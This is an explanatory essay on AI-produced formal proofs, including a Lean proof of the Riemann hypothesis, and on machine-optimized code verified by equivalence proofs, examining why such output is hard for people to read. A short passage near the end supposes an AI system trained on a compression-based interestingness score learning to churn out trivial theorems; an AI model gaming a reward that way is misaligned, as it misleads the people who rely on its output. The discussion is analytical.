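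Unlike AlphaProof's solutions, these results came as papers in ordinary mathematical prose. They are hard to follow partly because there are so many of them, and reading one a day would take two years. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs from the release and confirming that they were internally consistent without understanding any of them.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much longer, at 13 million lines, but less mysterious, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s and specialists know why it is true. They lacked a version that a computer could check. According to Anthropic, Claude's work on it began on 7 August 2026 and produced 29,511 theorems. Each was a "card" in a shared network that recorded which theorems depended on which others. Without automatically generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million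 lines, or some 350 per theorem. Mathlib averages eight or nine, although many of its theorems are much simpler. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his computer ran out of memory while checking it. He succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Nobody is likely to read those 13 million lines. Anyone who wants to understand Fermat's Last Theorem can instead study the proof people already have, but no such proof existed for the Riemann hypothesis.

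### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found his proof with an internal Claude model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his timeline of the work, which starts with an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. At least one result from the October release was therefore clear enough for a reader to see how to use it and build on it within weeks.

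On 20 November he released a four-page announcement and 175,187 files of Lean code, by the count in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes are spread over sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... The Lean community's checks left no serious doubt that the proof was correct.

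People do know the outline of the strategy. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The argument turns on a weighted count of the primes. Let Λ(n) be the natural logarithm of p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, so that 2, 4 and 8 all have the weight log 2, or about 0.69. For a given y, add up

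Λ(n) × (y/n − 1)

for every n up to y. The total should be close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For y = 10 the sum is 9.11 and the formula gives 7.25, a difference of 1.86.

Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to this difference, and the wave's height grows like y^β, where β is the zero's real part. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, every relevant zero has β = 1/2 and all the waves grow like √y. A zero with a larger β would produce a wave that eventually outgrew the others. Because waves go up as well as down, an upper limit on the difference is enough to rule out such a zero. The proof establishes an upper limit only slightly larger than √y for positive combinations of such differences, in which the waves from a misplaced zero cannot cancel out. The limit holds only on certain stretches, from some number Y to Y^(3/2), but this is enough because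 there are such stretches as far out as one likes. A symmetry of the zeta function then excludes relevant zeros with β less than 1/2 too.

The hard part is the upper limit; Naskręcki's guide treats everything after it as well understood. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge calls the argument for the limit a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument was a more elementary proof of a result André Weil had proved in the 1940s, an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis centred on finite number systems. His method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

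This is hard to copy for the primes because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives. The replacement is a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested that for primes up to X the chain should have about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

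This still falls far short of explaining why the limit holds. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people know all of that well. Alpöge has acknowledged that he has little mastery of some of the theory involved. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." By then Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

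Some of the difficulty was avoidable. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to post because it would be unreadable "slop", and newspapers around the world repeated the number. Three days later he apologized. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the figure had been a joke. He admitted that the Lean code was full of rubbish but stood by the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had made the text as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny. It gives the real length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. Neither number is a good guide to how much space an explanation would need. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

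On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that several readers using AI models found problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett, a public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Readers could follow Masullo's prose well enough to find this gap, but they can learn very little from Alpöge's code, even though it has no gap.

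### Three results from the same day

Alpöge contributed to two other results that came out on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked all three by how "digested" they were. By digestion he means the work through which other mathematicians come to understand, explain and absorb a result. The top result was a theorem about the Euler equations, which describe an idealized fluid without friction. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved, with heavy help from AI, that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They had both a Lean proof and a paper that people can read.

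Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations. Their theorem is stronger than OpenAI's theorem of September because the fluid needs no push from outside. Tao judged the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it still needed a professional write-up. The strategy is to find a flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. The equations allow a pattern to recur at, for example, half the size if it runs through its cycle four times as fast and its speeds double. If the first cycle takes one second, the later ones take 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, so infinitely many cycles are over after 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed has grown without limit. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find a flow that almost does this, then proved that an exact one lies close by. Specialists had expected that a proof might go this way,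 so they could grasp the plan before anyone had polished the details.

The last proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was enormous and existed only in Lean. Tao expected that mathematicians would need some time to digest it, but pointed out that they could at least ask its human author.

All three results appeared on the same day, share an author, relied heavily on AI and have formal proofs in Lean, but one was readable, one was partly readable and one was not. Some of the difference comes from the subject matter, since the Riemann proof uses far more advanced machinery, and some comes from how much explanation people had written before release. Alpöge chose to publish the Riemann proof four days after finishing it and leave the exposition for later.

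### AI proofs that people can read

Several AI proofs from 2026 are short. On 10 July OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines contains a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice, unless some line is the only connection between two parts of the network. If the network is a map, the borders of its regions usually form such a collection, because each stretch of border belongs to two regions. The hard cases are networks that cannot be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing.

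The AI model was prompted to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) reports that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried. Noga Alon of Princeton University was surprised by how short the proof was. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspected that experts had neglected the problem because of its reputation, and that AI would find more "easy" solutions to supposedly hard problems.

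Counterexamples can be even shorter. In July an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, with a counterexample 216 characters long. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, writes that others had verified the result by the next morning. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant built from a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first. A mathematician can compute the counterexample's determinant by hand and then confirm that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two inputs with the same output. This proves the conjecture false but doesn't show how anyone could have guessed which map to try.

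Mathematicians were quickly able to work with other results. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, the mathematician Will Sawin received the proof by email at the start of a weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving on it. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a lesser result about the zeros of the zeta function, which it wrote up as a paper. Anthropic says that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the paper to see how it related to earlier work, while another staff member worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean.

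These examples are probably not typical, because weaker systems could solve problems with short proofs first, and journalists are more likely to write about a proof if an expert can explain it. The examples do show that an AI system can produce an argument that people can follow, sometimes after a lot of editing. ChatGPT solved Erdős problem 1196 in the spring of 2026, but according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the raw proof was "quite poor" and an expert had to work out what it was trying to do. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. Everyone who had worked on it before had started with the same few steps, including restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept the problem in its original form and applied a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that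 nobody had thought to use on this problem.

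## How can machine-optimized code be proved correct when nobody can read it?

A readable version of a program often exists before the unreadable one. Someone writes a plain program, a machine searches for a faster one that does the same job, and a proof only has to show that the two always give the same results. A superoptimizer is software that searches for the shortest or fastest equivalent of a piece of code.

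Superoptimizers work on assembly code, in which each line is a single instruction to the processor. Most instructions act on registers, a few slots inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. People usually write in a language such as C++, which a compiler translates into assembly.

### From trying every program to proving two programs equal

The idea dates from 1987, when Massalin's *Superoptimizer* described a program that generated every sequence of one instruction from a chosen list, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matched the original program. An exact comparison, which turned both programs into logical formulas, could handle only about 40 candidates a second. Massalin therefore ran each candidate on a few chosen inputs, which exposed most wrong programs immediately, and got through 50,000 a second. So few wrong programs survived that Massalin dropped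 the exact comparison and checked the survivors by reading them.

One of the results computes the sign of a whole number x, which is 1, 0 or −1. A compiler of the time needed nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four. It uses the carry, an extra bit that records when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows, and never tests whether x is positive. x starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in d1.

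| Instruction | Effect | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0, d0 | Double x, which pushes its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| subx d1, d1 | Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| negx d0 | Subtract d0 and the carry from 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| addx d1, d1 | Double d1 and add the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

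Massalin explains that the third line sets the carry whenever d0 is not zero. This explanation fails for one input, the most negative 32-bit number, −2³¹. It has a single 1 in binary, which doubling pushes out, leaving zero in d0. The program still gives the right answer, but only because the second line leaves the carry at 1 and the third line subtracts that as well. Massalin tested the program on −1,000, 0 and 456, then on every number from −1,024 to 1,024. A program that went wrong only at −2³¹ would have passed all these tests, and a reader could easily have missed the error too.

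In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken used a proof instead of a human reader to check optimized code. They also gave up trying every possible program, because the processors they worked with have nearly 400 kinds of instruction. Their system, STOKE, starts from one sequence of instructions and keeps making random changes, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one.

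STOKE gives each candidate a score that combines the number of wrong bits in its output on a set of test inputs with an estimate of its running time. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−0.1Δ), or about 37% when Δ is 10. If it rejected every change that raised the score, it would soon get stuck at a program that no single change could improve.

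STOKE can run nearly 500,000 tests a second but attempt fewer than 100 proofs a second, so it attempts a proof only when a candidate passes every test. As with the averaging formula, a solver then looks for a counterexample, which in this case is a starting state from which the original program and the candidate would end differently. If the solver finds one, it becomes a new test. If none exists, the two programs are equivalent, and nobody has to read the new one. The method covers only code without loops, though STOKE can work on the loop-free parts of a longer program.

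The best-known example is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, 16 fewer than the compiler GCC produced at its highest standard setting, and is 1.6 times faster. It is also slightly faster than the version experts wrote by hand. Its line `mov edx, edx` copies a register to itself, which on these processors also clears the upper half of the register. The answer depends on that, but a reader tidying up the code might well delete the line because it looks redundant.

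Search can also make code clearer. Another test program turned a into b, b into c and c into a, using a dense formula of binary operations that GCC translated literally. STOKE replaced the formula with the obvious method of comparing the input with each value and picking the next one.

### AlphaDev and the line that looks like a mistake

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to sorting. Programs that sort long lists usually break them into short ones, so they repeatedly call routines that sort three, four or five items. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treated writing such a routine as a single-player game, much as AlphaProof later did with proofs. At each move, their system, AlphaDev, adds an instruction, and its reward depends on whether the program sorts the test inputs and how fast or short it is.

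The table gives the number of instructions in each routine.

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three items | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly four items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly five items | 46 | 42 |
| Up to three items | 33 | 21 |
| Up to four items | 66 | 37 |
| Up to five items | 115 | 63 |

The human-written routine for sorting three items, A, B and C, compares pairs and swaps any in the wrong order. It first puts B and C in order, then A and C, then A and B. Each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two moves that happen only if the comparison has a certain result. Three loads from memory and three stores bring the total to 18.

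AlphaDev saves one copy in the last two steps. After the first step B is at most C, so C cannot be smaller than B, and

min(A, B, C) = min(A, B).

The human routine compares B with min(A, C), which it computed in the second step, while AlphaDev's routine can compare B with the original A, which is still in a register.

The shortened part looks wrong on its own because it is supposed to find the smallest of three numbers but ignores one of them. Given 2, 3 and 1, it fails. In the full routine, the first step would have reordered these to 2, 1 and 3, and the shortened part works on that input.

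| Output | Formula | From 2, 3, 1 | From 2, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | min(A, B) | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | max(min(A, C), B) | 3 | 2 |
| Largest | max(A, C) | 2 | 3 |

Nothing in the three formulas mentions the condition that B is at most C. DeepMind's announcement, Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, says that the step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". A programmer who took it for a mistake describes the experience in Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*. Justine ran the published fragment by itself on 3, 1 and 2 and got 2, 1 and 3. (Justine's translation had reversed the comparisons, so it needed the last two numbers in descending order.)

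The explanation was in a comment in libc++, a standard library for C++ programs, to which DeepMind had contributed the new routines. According to the comment, the code assumes that two of the values are already in order. DeepMind's team had worked out what AlphaDev's instructions did and rewritten them in C++, so a programmer can follow the version in the library.

### Thirteen tests that amount to a proof

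AlphaDev's routines only compare numbers and move them around, so what they do depends on the order of the numbers, not their size. Counting ties, three numbers can come in 13 orders, four in 75, and five in 541. AlphaDev tested every order, which proves the routines correct, just as trying all 65,536 pairs did for the eight-bit average.

Eight numbers have 545,835 possible orders, counting ties, which is too many to test each time AlphaDev changes a program. Under a classic theorem, a network of compare-and-swap steps that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every other list too, which would leave only 256 tests for eight numbers. But Mankowitz and colleagues found that the theorem does not hold for assembly code, where the comparison and the moves are separate instructions. They give a program of 26 instructions that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on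 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved a version of the theorem that restricts how a program may use its conditional moves, and relied on it for the longer routines. Tests can therefore show that those routines are correct without anyone reading them, provided the proof is right.

The new routines cut the time for sorting five items by up to about 70%, and for sorting more than 250,000 items by about 1.7%. Saving one instruction in 18 cannot explain a 70% gain. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches, which are points where the next instruction depends on a condition. Justine notes that compilers put many branches into the older code. On one Intel processor, though, sorting longer lists of decimal numbers became up to 2% slower, and Justine's sorting program ran about 7% faster without the special routines for short lists.

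Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved, by going through roughly 10³² possibilities, that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. The next month, Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a 15-instruction program that looks up the answer in a small table and a 14-instruction program that contains a loop. AlphaDev's search didn't allow for table lookups or loops. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions but ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction program.

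Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, then used a more systematic search that runs on a laptop and finds such routines about 100 times faster than AlphaDev did. For three items, they listed all the shortest routines and timed each one to find the fastest. For four items, they proved that the minimum is 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, so AlphaDev could only equal the human routine for four items, because no shorter one exists with this set of instructions.

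### Fast cryptography with a readable original

Sorting three numbers is simple enough for people to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Cryptographic code is much longer, and an error may expose secrets. It is also one of the few fields where compilers are not good enough. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) point out in *CryptOpt* that experts have therefore written many of the critical routines directly in assembly. Their slides describe the traditional method as optimizing by hand and being "super careful", and quote the cryptographer Thomas Pornin's verdict that this has failed.

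A system called Fiat Cryptography starts instead from a mathematical description. Curve25519, which helps to secure web connections, needs multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means multiplying two numbers, dividing by 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and keeping the remainder. That description fits on a line, but the code is much longer. A 255-bit number takes up at least four 64-bit registers, so multiplying two such numbers by the ordinary method takes at least 16 smaller multiplications, plus additions to combine the results. Fiat Cryptography generates the code together with a proof in Rocq that it matches the description. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), its routines have replaced unverified ones in BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library.

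CryptOpt makes this code faster. The 16 multiplications can run in many orders and use many registers, and small differences affect the speed. CryptOpt makes random changes and times the results on the processor. A formally verified checker then proves that the final assembly is equivalent to the code from Fiat Cryptography. Kuepper and colleagues report that this produced the fastest known arithmetic for Curve25519 and Bitcoin's curve on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors.

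SLOTHY, a tool for Arm processors, leaves more of the work to people. In *Fast and Clean*, Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues (2024) explain that the developer chooses the instructions and writes them in a clear order. SLOTHY then changes only the order, the choice of registers and the way successive rounds of a loop overlap. It gives a solver a detailed model of the processor, including how long each instruction takes, and the solver looks for the best arrangement. A processor often has to wait for one result before it can continue, and a good arrangement fills that time with instructions that don't depend on the result.

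Their paper illustrates this with a short program that doubles a number A twice and squares a number B twice. In the table, q0 and q1 are registers.

| Line | Clean version | Rearranged version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A into q0 | Load A into q0 |
| 2 | Double q0 | Double q0 |
| 3 | Double q0 | Load B into q1 |
| 4 | Store q0 in A | Double q0 |
| 5 | Load B into q0 | Square q1 |
| 6 | Square q0 | Store q0 in A |
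| 7 | Square q0 | Square q1 |
| 8 | Store q0 in B | Store q1 in B |

A reader can still separate the two calculations in eight lines, but hardly anyone could in several hundred. A program can compare the original and optimized versions by drawing a diagram of each, with a point for every instruction and an arrow from it to each instruction that uses its result. If the diagrams are the same, both versions do the same calculations on the same values.

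Like AlphaDev's shortcut, the rearranged version depends on a condition that isn't stated in the code. It loads B before it stores A, so A and B must be in different places in memory. If they were the same place and it held 3, the clean version would leave 12⁴ = 20,736 there and the rearranged one would leave 3⁴ = 81. Any proof that the two versions are equivalent has to assume this condition, and any program that uses the rearranged version has to satisfy it.

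Abdulrahman and colleagues tested SLOTHY on signal processing and cryptography code for four Arm processors. In every case the result matched or beat the best earlier code, much of it tuned by hand. They argued that nobody needs to trust SLOTHY because its output can be checked separately, but they had built only part of the checker.

Engineers have since gone further and proved some of the SLOTHY-optimized Arm code in use correct in HOL Light, the proof assistant behind most of the formal Kepler proof. This code is in Amazon's cryptographic library AWS-LC and in the open-source project mlkem-native, which implements ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs are about the final machine code, so if SLOTHY made a mistake, the proof would fail. They depend on an accurate formal model of what each Arm instruction does. A proof that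 code gives the right answers also does not show how long it takes to run, which matters in cryptography because timing can reveal a key.

There may not be much speed left to gain from rearranging instructions. *System-Level Optimization Beyond Cryptographic Kernels* (2026) starts with a version of ML-KEM that SLOTHY had already optimized for a small Arm processor, and tries other kinds of improvement. Changes such as moving code to faster memory saved at most about 2.5% of the running time. The largest saving came from a change that is easy to understand and needed no obscure code, which was to store certain public values and reuse them instead of recomputing them for every message. This saved up to 74.6% when creating a shared key and 58.8% when recovering it. These figures are for one processor and depend on how often a device can reuse the stored values.

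### How this differs from an ordinary compiler

Programmers read and edit source code, and very few ever look at the instructions a compiler makes from it. With CryptOpt and SLOTHY, people likewise work on a readable version while a machine produces the fast one, and a proof guarantees that both give the same answers. Someone who wants to know why the code works can therefore study the readable version.

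Ordinary compilers usually come without such a proof. Programmers trust them because they are so widely used that serious errors tend to be found. Compilers also mostly improve code through a series of small changes, each of which some engineer understood, such as the substitution for averages that Tkachov proposed for GCC. In principle, a patient person could retrace these changes. Schkufza and colleagues note that no sequence of small, safe changes leads from GCC's version of the multiplication routine to STOKE's. A proof therefore has to compare the two versions directly.

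Another option is to prove once that the compiler never makes a mistake. *Formalization of security* mentions a compiler for μCryptol, a language for writing cryptography, that was proved correct this way in the proof assistant ACL2. This is sensible when the compiler follows fixed rules. For a random search or a neural network, it is much easier to check each result, as Necula and Lee's operating system did with programs from unknown suppliers.

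With either kind of proof, the optimized code keeps any mistakes in the source. A superoptimizer could find a faster version of the faulty averaging step that Bloch described and prove it equivalent for every input, but with eight-bit numbers the new version would still get the average of 200 and 100 wrong.

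## Why are machine-found proofs hard to read, and can they be rewritten for people?

A superoptimizer starts from a program that somebody already understands, but an AI prover usually starts from a bare statement. Developers train the prover mainly by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, and the checker will accept a proof that establishes the same fact in forty places, includes claims it never uses and labels its claims h1 to h900. A mathematician writing for colleagues would clean this up, at least to satisfy referees. The training doesn't encourage this if tidy and messy proofs earn the same reward. Developers could also reward readability, though that can reduce accuracy somewhat.

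### What a lemma saves

Suppose a proof needs the same 100-line argument in 50 places. Writing it out every time takes 5,000 lines, while stating it once as a lemma and citing it in one line at each place takes 100 + 50 = 150.

Lemmas can also rely on other lemmas, and then the savings in length multiply. If each lemma in a chain cites the previous one twice, the tenth lemma's proof, written out in full, contains 2⁹ = 512 copies of the first lemma's proof, and the thirtieth's contains more than 500 million. When proofs cite lemmas instead of repeating their proofs, each new lemma in the chain adds only a few lines.

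Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues measured this effect in Mathlib in *Compression is all you need* (2026). They calculated how long each of some 460,000 definitions and theorems would be with every reference replaced by what it refers to, down to Lean's basic vocabulary. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, and there are about 300 layers. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Yet the entries as Lean users see them hardly get longer with depth, and their median length stays between about 50 and 120 words and symbols.

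Logicians studied the same effect long before Lean existed. They call the use of an intermediate claim, or lemma, a *cut*, and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in pure logic. Anyone can remove one by copying the proof of the claim into every place that relies on it, but this can make the whole proof enormously longer. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, recounts that Statman and Orevkov later found proofs that grow beyond any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) when their cuts are removed. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of a proof that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

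Computers face the same limit. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) that even AI agents a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. An AI system that proves hard theorems must therefore use lemmas, but it may not use them well.

### How well OpenAI's proofs use their lemmas

Aryal tested this on the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. The release included 524 Lean projects totaling 26 million lines, too many for Aryal's laptop, so Aryal compiled a random sample of 96, with about 36,000 theorems. Aryal compared these with Mathlib, two research projects written by people, and three smaller sets of AI proofs. Lean turns the tactics an author types into a complete derivation, called a proof term, which the kernel checks. Aryal measured the proof terms using software that Anthropic's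 Claude Code wrote to Aryal's instructions.

Stating a claim separately has a small cost of its own. By Aryal's count, a claim that takes p steps to prove and that the proof uses u times saves space only if

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

For the 100-line argument used 50 times, the left side is 4,900 and the right side is 51. For a claim used once, the left side is zero, so stating it separately always makes the proof slightly longer.

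OpenAI's proofs contain about three times as many intermediate claims per step as Mathlib's, but they use 82% of these claims only once and never use 2%. As a result, 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer than they would be without the claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

Aryal also checked whether the proofs could have been shorter. The software removed every intermediate claim, searched what was left for repeated passages, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be if each worthwhile repeat appeared only once. Mathlib's proofs had achieved 73% of the possible reduction in length, and OpenAI's had achieved 31%.

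| Collection | Proofs measured | Longer because of their claims | Possible saving achieved | The same, without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 143,448 | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 3,195 | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (AI) | 3,553 | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam competition (AI) | 353 | 67% | 30% | – |
| Mathematical Olympiad (AI) | 29 | 55% | 33% | – |

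The last column covers only proofs that call no automation. Some Lean tactics settle routine arithmetic automatically and write a long, repetitive certificate into the proof term. Authors can't name a passage inside such a certificate, so it is unfair to count the repetition against them. About 21% of OpenAI's proofs call automation, compared with 4% of Mathlib's. Leaving those proofs out gives a better comparison and narrows the gap to 55% against 86%.

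Length does not explain the gap either. Aryal sorted the proofs by size, and Mathlib did better in every group from 30 steps upwards. Mathlib's contributors also review and shorten one another's proofs before accepting them, whereas OpenAI's proofs are closer to first drafts. The human research projects are a fairer comparison in this respect, and they still achieved 82% of the possible saving, although there are only 11 of them, from two teams.

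These checks did not support several of Aryal's first impressions. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps compared with 18.5, but most of the difference comes from automation, and the human research proofs have a median of 29. OpenAI's proofs leave 12% of their assumptions unused, compared with 8% in Mathlib and 14% in the research projects. After 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than Mathlib by splitting its arguments into separate lemmas, but the difference was no longer significant after 94.

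Another early result was misleading in the opposite direction. Aryal trained a statistical model to predict each step of a Mathlib proof from the step before it, and it predicted OpenAI's proofs just as well as Mathlib's, but only because OpenAI's superfluous claims are so predictable. Among proofs without such claims, OpenAI's were harder to predict. A similar model trained on Mathlib's source text was much worse at predicting OpenAI's text, but 76% of that gap came from differences in how lemmas and variables were named.

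OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's also differ in the kinds of step they use. Aryal reduced each step to its general form, such as "combine two equations into a third", and compared how often each form occurs. OpenAI's mix differed from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as a random sample of Mathlib differs from the rest of Mathlib. With automation discounted, the multiple was still between 3.4 and 3.9. Aryal did not control this comparison for subject matter, so some of the difference may be due to OpenAI's projects covering different mathematics.

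Aryal used one unusual method to catch errors, comparing the measurements with theorems about proofs. The first results violated one of these theorems in more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs, which meant the software was wrong. Aryal found two mistakes in it, and after further corrections the theorem held for every proof.

The main results therefore look solid, but they are weaker evidence about legibility than the percentages suggest. Stating every worthwhile repeat only once would make an OpenAI proof, on average, only about 8% shorter than it would be with no intermediate claims, and the existing claims already save about 2%. Better reuse would halve the length of only 1.1% of the proofs, so repetition inside individual proofs can hardly be the main reason why people struggle with them. Aryal's method also recognizes only exact repeats. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in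 general form and apply it to different cases, and nobody has yet measured at this scale how well AI proofs do this.

The 40% figure is also hard to interpret, because a claim that saves no space may still help a reader. Aryal's example is a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first shows that a ≤ c, then uses this claim once. Removing the claim shortens the proof term, but most people would rather see it. Mathlib's proofs too use 74% of their intermediate claims only once, presumably for this reason.

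### Whether shorter proofs are easier to understand

In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky wrote a thesis about software for understanding programs. The software replaced familiar patterns in code with names, which was meant to make the code shorter and clearer. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests judging proofs the same way, by their size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Ideas already in the library don't add to a proof's size. A proof that repeats an argument instead of naming it is longer and harder to follow. Letovsky admits that many people think comprehensibility can't be that simple, but replies that elegance, symmetry and abstraction often make a proof shorter too.

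How readable a proof is depends heavily on whether the reader knows the definitions it uses. Aksenov and colleagues found a Mathlib entry about vector bundles that is seven words and symbols long but expands to about 10⁴⁸ when its definitions are written out. People who know the definitions can read it easily, but it is meaningless to anyone else. An AI system could invent thousands of efficient definitions and use them to write very short proofs, but people would have to learn those definitions before they could read the proofs.

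Some short formulas and proofs are hard to understand even when the reader knows every symbol. One formula for averaging two numbers, (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1), is much shorter than the argument that explains it. People made AlphaProof's Olympiad solution readable by adding comments, which made it longer.

Aksenov and colleagues argue, more modestly, that the mathematics people value is the small part of all valid mathematics that definitions can compress. Most of the rest cannot be compressed at all. A typical true statement of the form "this logical formula has no solution" probably has no short proof, whatever definitions anyone introduces. The theorem about Pythagorean triples that has a 200-terabyte proof may also have no short one, though nobody has shown this.

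They also considered using compression to measure how interesting a theorem is, for instance by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very highly, but so would the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than k symbols. That statement can be short even when k is extremely large, while any proof of it needs at least on the order of √k symbols. Few mathematicians would care about such a theorem for one particular k, but an AI system trained to maximize this kind of score could easily learn to produce more theorems like it.

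### Tools that shorten proofs and tools that would explain them

Machines are well suited to shortening formal proofs. The formal statement stays the same and the kernel checks every new version, so a tool can try any change and keep the ones that pass. Aryal lists several such tools. ProofOptimizer (2025), a model trained to simplify proofs, more than halves their length on competition problems. LeanPolish (2026) supplies tens of thousands of small edits that shorten Lean proofs, and Proof-Refactor (2026) extracts reusable lemmas from generated ones. AI proofs can also be short from the start. The first language-model prover for Lean, in 2021, produced some proofs that were shorter than Mathlib's versions.

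The largest reduction so far is in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The original proof had 17 million lines, and the version that a group at Anthropic posted five days later has about 76,000. A team of specialists could realistically read that many, but they would still have to work out what the argument is about.

Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, calls the missing step *autoexplanation*. It would turn a formal proof, written to certify a result, into one written to communicate it. This is the reverse of autoformalization, in which AI translates written mathematics into formal proofs. Farmer thinks that putting a formal proof into English is relatively easy, but that the English will be just as tedious as the original. One example is the prose version of the Riemann proof, which Alpöge decided not to post.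 By his account, its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater than 1/2 or less than it.

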